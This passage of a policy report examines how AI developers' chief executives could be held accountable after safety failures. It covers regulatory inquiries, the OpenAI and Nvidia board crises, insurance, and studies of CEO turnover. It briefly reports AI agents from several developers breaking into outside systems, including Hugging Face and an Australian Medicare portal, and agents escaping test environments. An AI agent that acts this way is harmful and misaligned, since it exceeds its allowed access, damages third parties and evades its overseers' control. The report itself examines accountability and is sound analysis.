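The accord could still affect oversight claims. A company that has set up the committee can more easily show that its board tried to monitor safety. But if the auditor sends that committee a critical report, the directors have a written red flag. An auditor who reported directly to the board would also address part of Toner's complaint about information, provided that the chief executive didn't choose the auditor or edit the findings. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's dismissals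 of safety staff show the dangers of such self-policing.

Stronger federal law will be hard to pass. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to beat a filibuster after the Democrats' large gains in the 2026 elections. But overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. He sees signs that whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reports to Congress could win majorities that large. Both measures would help outsiders learn about a failure, but the board would still decide whether the leader stays.

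### The inquiries of 2026

The FTC's inquiry became public on 30 September, a day after the accord was signed (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). It covers the whole industry, including Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, a research group that both companies had used to examine incidents involving their agents. Reuters described it as the first official American enforcement action over out-of-control agents, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

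On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for information, each more than 50 pages long, on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, but didn't say which ones. By early November it had announced no legal action against either company and no sanction against any executive. A demand for testimony obliges executives to account for what they knew, but it doesn't accuse them of anything.

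The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Reuters that logs showed the systems had been following instructions and had not acted on their own. Some researchers would dispute how much that explains, since an agent can follow an instruction by means that nobody approved. But the claim could put leaders in a worse legal position, because if an agent did what the company's staff told it to do, investigators can ask who gave the instruction and who approved the test.

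Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Senators can question a chief executive in public and obtain documents that a board has never seen, but they can't fine or dismiss anyone at a private company. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors. In public reports up to early November, no AI developer's chief executive had lost their post because of these proceedings.

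### When governments punish caution

A government could also use its power to threaten careless leaders against those who are cautious. In February 2026, Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with the company in August and found the government's actions retaliatory, but that a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

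The direct loss of business was small. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. The company was more worried that commercial customers and partners would leave too. In June, the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models worldwide, and Anthropic disabled them for every customer to comply. The department later lifted the restrictions. Export controls can have a security purpose, so these may not have been a punishment, but they show how quickly a government can interrupt a developer's sales.

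Anthropic's prospectus warns of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its position on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It also warns of "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel" (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas* notes that the filing lists possible risks and doesn't establish that the government has taken any such action.

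None of these measures removed Amodei. On the coalition view, though, they could weaken him, because researchers worried about their visas or investors worried about sales might prefer a leader with better relations in Washington. A board could face pressure to replace a chief executive for being too careful, and could describe the change as protecting the business.

### What insurers could do

Insurers have a financial reason to prevent accidents that they would have to pay for. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out when this makes companies safer. Insurance also creates moral hazard, which means that companies have less reason to be careful because somebody else bears the loss. Insurers reduce harm only if their efforts to prevent it outweigh this effect. They can charge riskier customers more, leave customers to bear part of each loss, inspect their practices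 or refuse to cover them.

Insurance can do the most good where companies have too little reason to be careful without it. This can happen because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth 100 units has a 1% chance each year of causing 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 10 units a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only 1, so halving the risk saves it 0.5 units a year. Now suppose the law requires it to insure the first 500 units of harm, and the insurer prices the risk accurately. The premium is 5 units a year, so halving the risk saves the developer another 2.5 units a year.

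The benefit disappears if the insurer can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, because both then pay the same premium. Trout cites critics who found that some insurers set prices too low to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. He expects insurance to work best for catastrophes that mainly harm people other than a company's customers, since customers already punish a maker of dangerous products. He proposes that the law require AI developers to insure against catastrophic risks with a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. The law would bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but he states that it didn't fund the research.

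Such a market doesn't yet exist on the necessary scale. Anthropic's prospectus, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, says that no single insurer, and potentially not even "the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover a catastrophic incident. Insurers are also writing broad AI exclusions into ordinary policies.

Insurance for directors and officers could put more personal pressure on a leader. Anthropic already reports rising costs for this cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). If an insurer refused to renew it unless the chief executive left, the other directors would have to choose between keeping that person and keeping their own protection. But the same insurance usually pays when directors settle an oversight claim, so it also gives them less to fear from the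 courts.

### The case against personal liability

Able people may refuse to serve on boards if an accident could ruin them. Allen gave this reason for the high standard for liability in *Caremark*, writing that it "makes board service by qualified persons more likely". Some evidence comes from India, where Naaraayanan and Nielsen (2021), in *Does personal liability deter individuals from serving as independent directors?*, found that a reform making independent directors more liable for corporate misconduct deterred them from serving. An AI developer has particular reason to worry, because few people understand the technology well enough to question the chief executive, and most of those who do can find other work.

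Fear of liability can also make a board less useful. Directors might avoid asking for a frank assessment of a dangerous model if a written answer could become evidence against them. Britain's regime partly avoids this because a manager's liability depends on whether they took reasonable steps, so looking for problems and acting on them counts in the manager's favour.

Opponents also doubt that public agencies can judge AI developers well. The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main federal body for testing advanced models, resigned in July 2026 after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Developers submit their models for government review only if they choose to. An agency without steady leadership or guaranteed access to models would struggle to tell negligence from bad luck.

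A regulator could remove many careful leaders by mistake. Suppose 800 of 1,000 leaders are careful, and the regulator removes half of the careless ones and a tenth of the careful ones. It would remove 100 careless leaders and 80 careful ones, so about 44% of those removed would have done nothing wrong. The threat would still encourage care, because careless leaders would be five times as likely to lose their posts. If political hostility led the regulator to remove careful leaders at the same rate as careless ones, the threat would give leaders no reason to be careful.

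Developers' leaders might also shape the rules to suit themselves. In 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack perplexing and said the company would prefer a single federal standard, with thresholds to protect start-ups. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the leaders of both companies were still asking for tighter rules on 30 November 2026. They may well be sincere, but a chief executive can support strict rules for models without supporting a regulator's power to dismiss chief executives.

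## Can a board remove a chief executive whom staff and investors want?

Two of the best-known leaders in AI have lost their posts and regained them within two weeks. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and agreed four days later to take him back. Nvidia announced Jensen Huang's resignation in November 2026 and reinstated him 11 days later. OpenAI's directors had stopped trusting what Altman told them, and Nvidia's faced reports about Huang's private life and a suspected foreign intelligence operation, so neither case began with an AI accident. But both boards acted against a leader whom many staff and investors wanted to keep. A board that removed the head of a thriving developer after a safety failure would probably have to act against similar wishes.

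### Why OpenAI's directors lost trust

In 2023 three of the six members of OpenAI's board worked for the company: Altman, Greg Brockman (its president) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist). The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were independent and owned no shares in it. The board ran a non-profit without shareholders, so the directors chose and removed one another. This gave them more formal freedom from investors than most boards have. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power, but had no seat on the board.

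The directors had much less freedom in how they learned about the company. Karen Hao interviewed about 260 people for her book *Empire of AI*, which 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026) retells. She found that the directors relied mostly on Altman's reports and on personal contacts. Then two senior executives began to complain about him. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, told Toner that he made different promises to different people, so one private conversation could undo a division of work that managers had agreed on. Sutskever raised similar problems.

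A dispute over a research paper Toner had co-written made matters worse. The paper compared AI companies and said that ChatGPT's release had intensified competition, while Anthropic had held back its own model. Altman objected to the paper. According to Hao, he told Sutskever that another director agreed Toner should leave the board. Sutskever asked that director, who denied saying so and hadn't yet read the paper.

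The directors considered measures milder than removing Altman. Toner suggested setting him specific goals and reviewing them after 12 months, but Sutskever expected him to meet the goals without changing how he managed people. Sutskever and Murati gave the independent directors documents and screenshots. Sutskever said no single item was decisive, but the directors thought the material as a whole meant they could not rely on Altman.

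Sutskever described his part under oath in October 2025, in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, accusing Altman of persistent lying and of setting executives against each other. Most of the screenshots in it came from Murati. He had thought about Altman's removal for at least a year, but had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly to him. Directors with doubts behave in much the same way in Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's model. (Musk was suing over OpenAI's turn from charity to business, so no verdict in his case could settle whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman.)

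### From dismissal to return

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, the directors told Murati of their decision and asked her to become interim chief executive. She accepted, and said she was confident she could explain the change to Microsoft and the other executives. The directors told hardly anyone else, because they feared Altman would stop them if he found out. They didn't ask him to answer their concerns.

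Sutskever told Altman on a video call on Friday that he was fired. Sutskever and the three independent directors had made the decision. They announced that Altman had not been consistently candid with the board and that this had hindered its work. They also removed Brockman from the board but wanted him to stay at the company. He resigned within hours. At a staff meeting about two hours after the announcement, somebody asked whether a specific event had led to the decision. Sutskever said he couldn't give details.

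Investors and executives spent Saturday pressing for Altman's return. The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he had opposed the idea, and the talks soon ended. By Sunday Murati wanted Altman back, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there.

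On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed an open letter. They threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless every director resigned and the company reinstated him and Brockman. They said Microsoft had promised jobs for all of them. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

The parties agreed late on Tuesday 21 November that Altman would return as chief executive, but that neither he nor Brockman would sit on the board. Altman also accepted an independent investigation. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo, who had also voted for the dismissal, stayed with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat the following week.

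Altman and Brockman were off the board, so the independent directors still held three of the four remaining votes after Sutskever changed his mind. They could have refused any deal, but they might then have controlled a company with almost no staff.

### Why the staff sided with Altman

Many employees stood to lose money from Altman's dismissal because it put a planned sale of their shares in doubt. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead the purchase, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion. In an invented example, an employee hoping to sell $1 million of shares might have thought the sale had a 90% chance of going ahead with Altman but only 30% without him. The dismissal would then have cut that employee's expected proceeds by $600,000. Threatening to leave put much less money at risk, since a Microsoft executive had promised to match their pay.

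Money may not have been the main reason staff signed. They had heard an accusation against Altman without a single example, and the company had prospered under him. Some probably signed out of loyalty, or because they thought OpenAI would collapse anyway. The signatures were also public, so refusing took some courage once most colleagues had signed. The near-unanimous result is therefore better evidence of what staff were willing to do together than of how each of them judged Altman.

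The directors had misjudged this reaction. According to 中国企业家杂志, they thought Murati already ran much of the company's daily work and OpenAI's reputation would attract a good successor. Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected staff to cheer the removal, but hadn't expected them to feel strongly about it either.

### How far safety figured in the decision

OpenAI's official accounts all play down safety as a reason for Altman's dismissal. The day after, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap told staff that the decision had nothing to do with the company's safety practices. Shear wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

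The fullest official account comes from WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated Altman's dismissal. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without expecting to destabilise the company. OpenAI then returned Altman to the board.

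Safety plays a larger part in Toner's account. In a podcast interview in May 2024, she said that Altman hadn't told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), Altman told the board that an internal safety panel had approved three additions to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the records, she found approval for only one.

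These accounts are easier to reconcile than they look. The directors thought they couldn't rely on their chief executive's reports, some of which were about safety. They don't seem to have thought that a particular product was too dangerous to release. WilmerHale's summary could be accurate about the immediate cause and still leave out why it mattered so much to directors whose job was to supervise a potentially dangerous technology.

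Each account also has a weakness. Toner was defending her own decision. WilmerHale reported to a board that took office under the deal for Altman's return, and OpenAI never published the full report. The directors probably dismissed Altman because they doubted his candour on several subjects, including safety. No accident had forced them to act, so the case shows that directors can act before a disaster, but it doesn't show that they can make the decision last.

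### Huang's resignation

Nvidia makes most of the chips that developers use to train and run AI models. Huang had run it for 33 years, but he could not protect himself with votes. He owned about 3.5% of the company and had no super-voting shares. A majority of the 11 directors could remove him with or without cause, according to International Business Times' *Why Did Jensen Huang Resign So Fast?*

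In late October 2026, newspapers reported that he had close ties to Alice Huang (no relation), a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips. Outlook India, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes a board of long-standing investors, business partners and friends that was reluctant to act. Huang had reportedly denied the relationship when Nvidia questioned him, as far back as late 2025. On 6 November the *Financial Times* cited American officials who called the relationship romantic. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then confronted Huang at home. Huang admitted the relationship, and Teter urged the directors to act.

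On 8 November the board opened an independent investigation into whether Huang had been the target of a foreign intelligence effort. In the same statement, Nvidia said that the board "has confidence in Jensen and his leadership team" and had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised company secrets or national security. Huang told staff by email that he had been unfaithful to his wife.

Three days later the *New York Times* reported that Huang had had a second relationship, with an executive who reported directly to him. Within hours the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the board was preparing to oust him. The directors met remotely until late that night and, according to Bloomberg, gave him no choice but to resign.

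Nvidia gave no reason when it announced Huang's resignation on 12 November. Five days later the board's new chairman, Harvey Jones, said that Huang had "voluntarily resigned" after disclosing personal behaviour inconsistent with the company's code of conduct, as reported in NPR's *Nvidia board says it does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026). Jones refused to take questions about it. Huang was 63, so the age rule in Parrino's procedure would not class his exit as forced, but a researcher who accepted the press reports probably would.

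The public record doesn't support everything the headlines suggested. Huang has admitted the relationship with Alice Huang, but nobody involved had confirmed the second relationship when he resigned. American officials suspect that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. They have not concluded that she spied, according to Business Today's *'Correct and proper decision'*. Huang told Congress on 1 December that he didn't believe he had ever given her confidential information. The Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed for possible chip smuggling, which the company denies.

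### Huang's return

The campaign to bring Huang back began within a day. Two investment firms, Altimeter and Atreides, accepted that the decision was the board's but asked it to take its time over a successor and to consider Huang. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Joins 130,000 Petition Signers Demanding Jensen Huang Return* puts their combined stake at about $2.1 billion. Huang's 3.5% had been worth about $150 billion, which implies that the two firms held roughly 0.05% of the shares. That was too few to win a vote on their own, although other investors may have agreed with them.

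Supporters also circulated a petition asking for Huang's reinstatement while the investigation continued. By 16 November, 8,583 people who described themselves as current employees had signed it, about a fifth of the workforce, according to Financial Express' *'Bring Jensen back'*. The organisers didn't check identities. The petition included no threat to leave, but a forged letter, supposedly from senior executives, did. It repeated the OpenAI staff's 2023 demands almost point for point, and said its signatories would leave for a SpaceX project unless the whole board resigned and Huang returned.

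None of this persuaded the board at first. On 17 November Huang offered to return, and the same day Jones said the board did not intend to reinstate him. Nvidia had already hired a search firm to find his successor.

President Trump's administration then intervened. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, WFTV) cites an anonymous source who said Vice President JD Vance spent the weekend helping directors overcome their reservations. On Sunday 22 November, Trump publicly called for Huang's return, which Nvidia announced the next day. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said. He declined to say whether he had called into the board meeting, but the article quotes him as telling CNBC that he had been "represented at the board".

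Huang denies that President Trump pressured the board. According to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), Trump said the directors were easy to convince once the share price started to fall. Politicians like to take credit, so Trump's account isn't proof. But Nvidia says the board relied on the government's assurance about national security.

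That assurance may have had little basis. Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had testified that federal investigators had not questioned anyone at Nvidia about the affair. The Associated Press's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang faces a widening inquiry as livid lawmakers demand answers* reports that Congress is also examining the administration's efforts to keep Huang in office. The board had not finished its own investigation when it reinstated him.

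Huang returned under closer supervision. Jones, the first person to chair Nvidia's board, kept that post. The company set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls and national security, and began looking for a chief compliance officer. Most of OpenAI's directors, by contrast, lost their seats.

### The two cases side by side

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
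| Formal power | The board could dismiss Altman, and investors couldn't replace the directors | A majority of 11 directors could dismiss Huang |
| Unity of the board | Four of six voted for dismissal, and one of the four changed sides | Unanimous in accepting the resignation and in reversing it, despite reported doubts |
| Explanation | Lack of candour, without examples | None at first, then a breach of the code of conduct, without details |
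| Staff | More than 90% threatened to leave | About a fifth signed a petition, by its organisers' unverified count |
| Investors | Pressed for Altman's return; Microsoft offered jobs to him and the staff | Two small holders asked the board to consider Huang's return |
| Government | No known pressure on the board | Lawmakers demanded answers, while the president wanted Huang to stay and then to return |
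| Successor | Two interim leaders in three days | A long-serving finance chief as interim, but no conventional succession plan |

Nvidia's directors seem to have been in a stronger position than OpenAI's. Their interim chief executive, Colette Kress, had managed the company's finances since 2013, sales had doubled in a year, and most staff had not signed anything. Yet the directors reversed a unanimous decision days after publicly confirming it. Pressure from staff and investors was much weaker than at OpenAI, so it can hardly explain the reversal alone. The falling share price and the government's intervention are more likely causes, but outsiders can't easily separate their effects because both came in the same week.

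### Which view fits

The learning view explains the departures well. OpenAI's directors revised their opinion of Altman as complaints accumulated and acted without waiting for a disaster. Nvidia's directors expressed confidence in Huang on 8 November and withdrew it after another damaging report. News that was already public had also made it safer for them to act.

The learning view explains reinstatements less well. Between Friday and Tuesday, OpenAI's directors learned that dismissing Altman would do far more harm than they had assumed, but they learned nothing new about his honesty. A defender of the view can reply that the model always included that harm, and that a board should reverse a decision when it discovers that it underestimated the harm. The same reply works for Nvidia, whose falling share price suggested that investors valued Huang highly. But then the view predicts that a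 board will dismiss a leader when it expects little harm and reinstate the leader when the harm proves large, and the leader's fault hardly affects the final result.

On the coalition view, removing a chief executive is damaging because key supporters choose to make it so. This closely fits what happened at OpenAI, where the researchers, the investors and the supplier of computing power all backed Altman, and the directors gave way even though they still had the votes. Microsoft's offer of jobs was probably decisive, because it made the staff's threat to leave together credible. The staff had more reason to worry that their shares would lose value without Altman than to fear exclusion under a successor.

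Nvidia fits the coalition view only if the coalition includes the government. That is plausible, because Nvidia needs licences to export its most advanced chips to some markets, and an administration friendly to its leader is worth a lot to the company. But the view does not easily explain Huang's departure. The directors removed him, at least for 11 days, even though many of them were his friends and the president had backed him before he resigned.

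Altman and Huang both lost their posts, as the control view would predict, since neither had the votes to keep them. But the view does not explain why they came back. Huang had no more votes on 23 November than on 11 November, and Altman returned to a company whose investors could not elect a single director. So a leader without voting control is easier to dismiss than one who has it, but may be nearly as hard to keep out.

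The Nvidia case should also worry people who expect governments to threaten chief executives with removal. Lawmakers from both parties wanted Huang to answer questions, and one Republican senator had called on him to step down. The president, who had more influence over the company, wanted Huang back before the board or Congress had finished investigating. The chief executive of an AI developer might get the same help after an accident if they had friends in the White House.

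Two cases can't show how often this happens. Both are famous partly because the boards reversed themselves. A board that removes a chief executive quietly gets less attention, and one that is afraid to try leaves no record. The cases also aren't independent, since whoever forged the Nvidia letter had evidently learned from what happened at OpenAI. Both leaders ran companies whose value had grown enormously, so neither case shows how staff and investors would treat the head of a struggling developer.

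A real accident might also change how staff react. OpenAI's directors could not point to an injured user or an escaped system, only to private complaints. According to Hagey, they also felt they could not reveal how much of their evidence had come from Murati, who was by then running the company for them. Directors who acted on an outside inquiry into an accident could publish its findings without exposing a colleague. Researchers who had joined a company to make AI safe might then be less willing to sign a letter defending its leader, though those with shares to sell would still have a reason to sign.

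## How often do leaders lose their posts after a safety failure?

AI developers have had too few public safety failures to show how often leaders lose their posts after one. Other industries have had thousands of failures, from false financial statements to illegal pollution, and researchers have counted how many chief executives kept their posts afterward.

### The ordinary rate

Some chief executives are forced out every year without any scandal, so a count taken after a failure means little without the ordinary rate for comparison. exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025) covers the Russell 3000, an index of the 3,000 largest listed American companies. Over nine years, the firm classed between 48 (in 2017) and 134 (in 2024) departures a year as forced, or 1.6% to 4.5% of the companies. It classed about a third of all 2,705 departures in that period as forced, which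 is roughly 3.3% of companies a year. Taylor tried to explain a rate of about 2% among the 500 largest companies between 1970 and 2006.

Many studies follow leaders for longer than a year. At exechange's average rates, boards would force out about 6.5% of chief executives over two years, and about 19% would leave in total, including those forced out.

Safety hardly appears in these records. exechange links 44 of the departures to alleged misconduct. The reasons it lists include relationships with employees, disrespectful behaviour and one case of bribery, but none involves a dangerous product. Some of the 31% of announcements that gave no reason, or the 20% that cited performance, may have been for dismissals over safety.

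### False accounts

Accounting fraud has the highest removal rates. *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) tracked all 2,206 people whom American authorities held responsible in 788 enforcement actions between 1978 and September 2006. By the end of the enforcement period, 93% had lost their jobs, and companies had explicitly fired most of them. More than a quarter faced criminal charges. Managers were more likely to lose their jobs if the misconduct had cost shareholders a lot or if the company was well governed.

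The 93% figure is a poor guide to what happens after an ordinary failure, because everyone in the sample had already been named as a culprit. Enforcement can also take years, and many blameless managers change jobs in that time.

*Explaining CEO Retention in Misreporting Firms* (Beneish, Marshall and Yang, 2016) followed 427 chief executives whose companies had intentionally misreported their results, until two years after the public found out. Of these, 244 (57%) kept their posts and 43% did not. By exechange's figures, 19% of chief executives would ordinarily leave for any reason in two years, and boards would force out 6.5%. The comparison is rough because exechange's figures come from later years and a different set of companies.

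Beneish and colleagues also collected departure rates from other studies. These range from 29% for founders still running recently listed companies (Leone and Liu, 2010) to 88% for chief executives whom the Securities and Exchange Commission named in court filings. Hennes, Leone and Miller found in 2008 that 8% of chief executives left after their company corrected an innocent error in its accounts, compared with 49% after a deliberate irregularity.

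Beneish and colleagues' explanation resembles the learning view but also includes directors' own interests. Directors weigh the harm from keeping the chief executive, such as lawsuits and a damaged reputation, against the difficulty of finding somebody at least as good. A poor record before the misreporting made dismissal 17% more likely, and a ready successor on the board made it about 15% more likely. When neither consideration clearly outweighs the other, directors have more room to follow their own interests. Outside directors who had sold unusual amounts of stock at the same time as the chief executive, while the accounts were still false, were about 15% more likely to keep the chief executive.

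Leone and Liu couldn't tell whether founders are harder to remove because they know things about the company that nobody else does or because they have power over the board. They found that boards sometimes protected a founder by making the finance chief a scapegoat.

Founders run most of the leading AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, so if boards treated a safety failure like fraud, the 29% would be a better guess than the 88%. But nobody at an AI developer is known to have wanted its agents to break into outside computers, so a board may see such a break-in as closer to an innocent accounting error. The 8% for those errors is about what one would expect without any error.

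### Data breaches

A data breach is a closer parallel to an escaped agent, since both usually involve a computer system that the company failed to secure. Rajiv Banker and Cecilia Feng, writing for LSE's business blog, describe their study of whether executives were more likely to leave after a breach. They studied 348 firms from the magazine *InformationWeek*'s annual lists between 2008 and 2016, excluding executives who retired, died, were promoted or left in a merger. They also divided the breaches by cause.

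Chief information officers were more likely to leave after breaches caused by deficient systems, such as unpatched software. Neither theft by an employee or contractor nor human error, such as a lost laptop, affected their likelihood of leaving. Chief executives were more likely to lose their posts after breaches caused by deficient systems or human error. Finance chiefs were no more likely to leave after any kind of breach. Banker and Feng conclude that boards hold executives responsible for what they directly control.

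On that reasoning, a chief executive is more likely to lose their post when an agent escapes a badly built test environment than when a criminal misuses a model. The head of safety or security would also be at risk in the first case.

CIO's *Firms pay CEOs more, shareholders less in wake of data breach* reports on another study of breaches, in which Warwick Business School researchers examined 41 listed American companies whose breaches had reached the press. These companies were no more likely than others to fire their chief executive, and they tended to raise senior managers' pay over the next five years. Chief executives' average pay fell at companies that hackers had not targeted.

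The Warwick sample is too small to rule out a sizeable effect. At the ordinary rate, 41 companies would force out between one and two chief executives in a year. If breaches doubled the risk, the number would be between two and three, and chance could easily hide the difference.

Boards can also punish a leader without removing them. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?*, found that companies responded to attacks by reducing chief executives' bonuses and their incentives to take risks. This seems to conflict with the Warwick finding on pay, though total pay can be higher even when the bonus is smaller. A bonus cut would matter little to a founder with billions of dollars in shares.

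### Recalls and pollution

Paik, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *CEO turnover after product-harm crises*, found that American companies were more likely to replace their chief executives after recalling products because they could injure consumers, even after accounting for business performance. The effect was stronger at companies that were doing badly or had little financial slack.

Chief executives were also more likely to be replaced after recalls that were proactive or offered customers extensive remedies, which is surprising if boards reward responsible behaviour. Perhaps companies act fastest on their worst defects, or perhaps directors willing to order an expensive recall are also more willing to change the leader. Chief executives may also lose their jobs because they admit to a problem, which would give an AI developer's leader a reason to keep quiet about one.

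Pollution mostly harms people who are neither customers nor shareholders of the company responsible, and a serious AI accident might do the same. *Toxic CEOs, ESG Funds as Watchdogs, and the Labor Market Outcomes* (Lel, 2023) compared American companies that faced enforcement by the Environmental Protection Agency with companies that didn't, using data from 2002 to 2020. Chief executives were 1.8 percentage points more likely to be dismissed after enforcement, a relative increase of 20.6%.

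Those two figures imply an ordinary dismissal rate of about 8.7%, well above exechange's 3.3%, so Lel's measure probably includes some departures that exechange would class as voluntary. The violations were also mostly small, with an average cost to the company of about $178,000, including penalties and compliance work. Poisoning a river might make a chief executive's dismissal much more likely than a paperwork offence would, but an average over both can't show that difference.

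Most of the effect appeared after 2010, the year of BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, and it was larger at companies where funds with environmental or social aims held more of the shares. Two earlier studies of private lawsuits, covering 2000 to 2007, found no increase in turnover and no loss of seats on other boards. Lel attributes the difference to his study's later period and its use of proven violations, since some private lawsuits are frivolous.

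Publicity seems to matter even when shareholders lose nothing. *ESG and CEO turnover around the world*, by Colak, Korkeamäki and Meyer, examined corporate misbehaviour that affected the public, staff or the environment. Chief executives were significantly more likely to leave when media coverage reached extreme levels, even when the share price had not fallen. This is the best evidence that boards sometimes act for reasons other than money, although directors may be protecting their own reputations rather than acting out of concern for the people harmed.

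### Boeing, BP and Equifax

Boards that remove a chief executive after a disaster take from weeks to more than a year to do so. Boeing's first 737 Max crash was in October 2018 and the second in March 2019. The board removed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, as chairman in October 2019 and dismissed him from the company on 23 December, nearly 14 months after the first crash and more than nine after the second. By then regulators had publicly rebuked Boeing for pressing them to let the aircraft fly again, and the company had announced that it would stop building the plane. The directors said they needed a change to restore confidence.

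BP replaced its chief executive faster. The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers and starting an oil spill. On 27 July, 98 days later, BP announced that Tony Hayward would step down. He had made things worse by telling reporters that he would like his life back, and had then performed badly before Congress. BP waited until engineers had capped the well, which suggests that the directors didn't want to change leaders during the emergency.

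Equifax, a credit-reporting company, discovered in late July 2017 that hackers had entered its systems. On 7 September it told the public that the hackers had taken the records of about 143 million people. Its chief information officer and chief security officer left eight days later, and its chief executive, Richard Smith, left on 26 September. Equifax called his departure a retirement, but the board kept the right to reclassify it as a dismissal for cause.

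In all three cases, the directors acted only after outsiders had reacted to the disaster. Researchers would also be more likely to hear about these companies than about ones whose leaders stayed, so these cases illustrate how leaders are removed but can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

### The record at AI developers

Public safety failures at AI developers fit into a short table. For the developers' agents, it covers only the best-known events of 2026.

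| Event | Date | Who made it public | Chief executive | Board or owner | Lower ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise robotaxi drags a pedestrian | October 2023 | California's motor vehicle regulator revealed the dragging | Kyle Vogt resigned after 48 days | General Motors, the main owner, put its top lawyer in joint charge | Nine executives dismissed; about 900 jobs cut |
| xAI's Grok makes sexualised images of real people | December 2025 to January 2026 | Users and journalists | Elon Musk stayed | SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 | Some co-founders left; no established link |
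| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | July 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Sam Altman stayed | No known change | Two researchers who had worked on the inquiry later dismissed, for disputed reasons |
| OpenAI's agents target Australian government systems, including a Medicare portal | 2026 | OpenAI | Altman stayed | No known change | None known |
| Anthropic's agents break into outside systems | 2026 | Anthropic | Dario Amodei stayed | No known change | None known |
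| Meta's agents break into outside systems | 2026 | Meta | Mark Zuckerberg stayed | No known change | None known |
| Google's agents break into outside systems | 2026 | Google | Sundar Pichai stayed | No known change | None known |

Cruise, which ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, is the only developer in the table whose chief executive left. On 2 October 2023, another car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran into her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of omitting the dragging from its account of the crash. Vogt, the chief executive and a co-founder, resigned on 19 November, a day after telling staff that he took responsibility for the company's situation.

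Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, later blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators. It didn't find that anyone had set out to deceive regulators. Cruise's employees had tried to play the full video in meetings with officials, but a bad internet connection interfered, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud.

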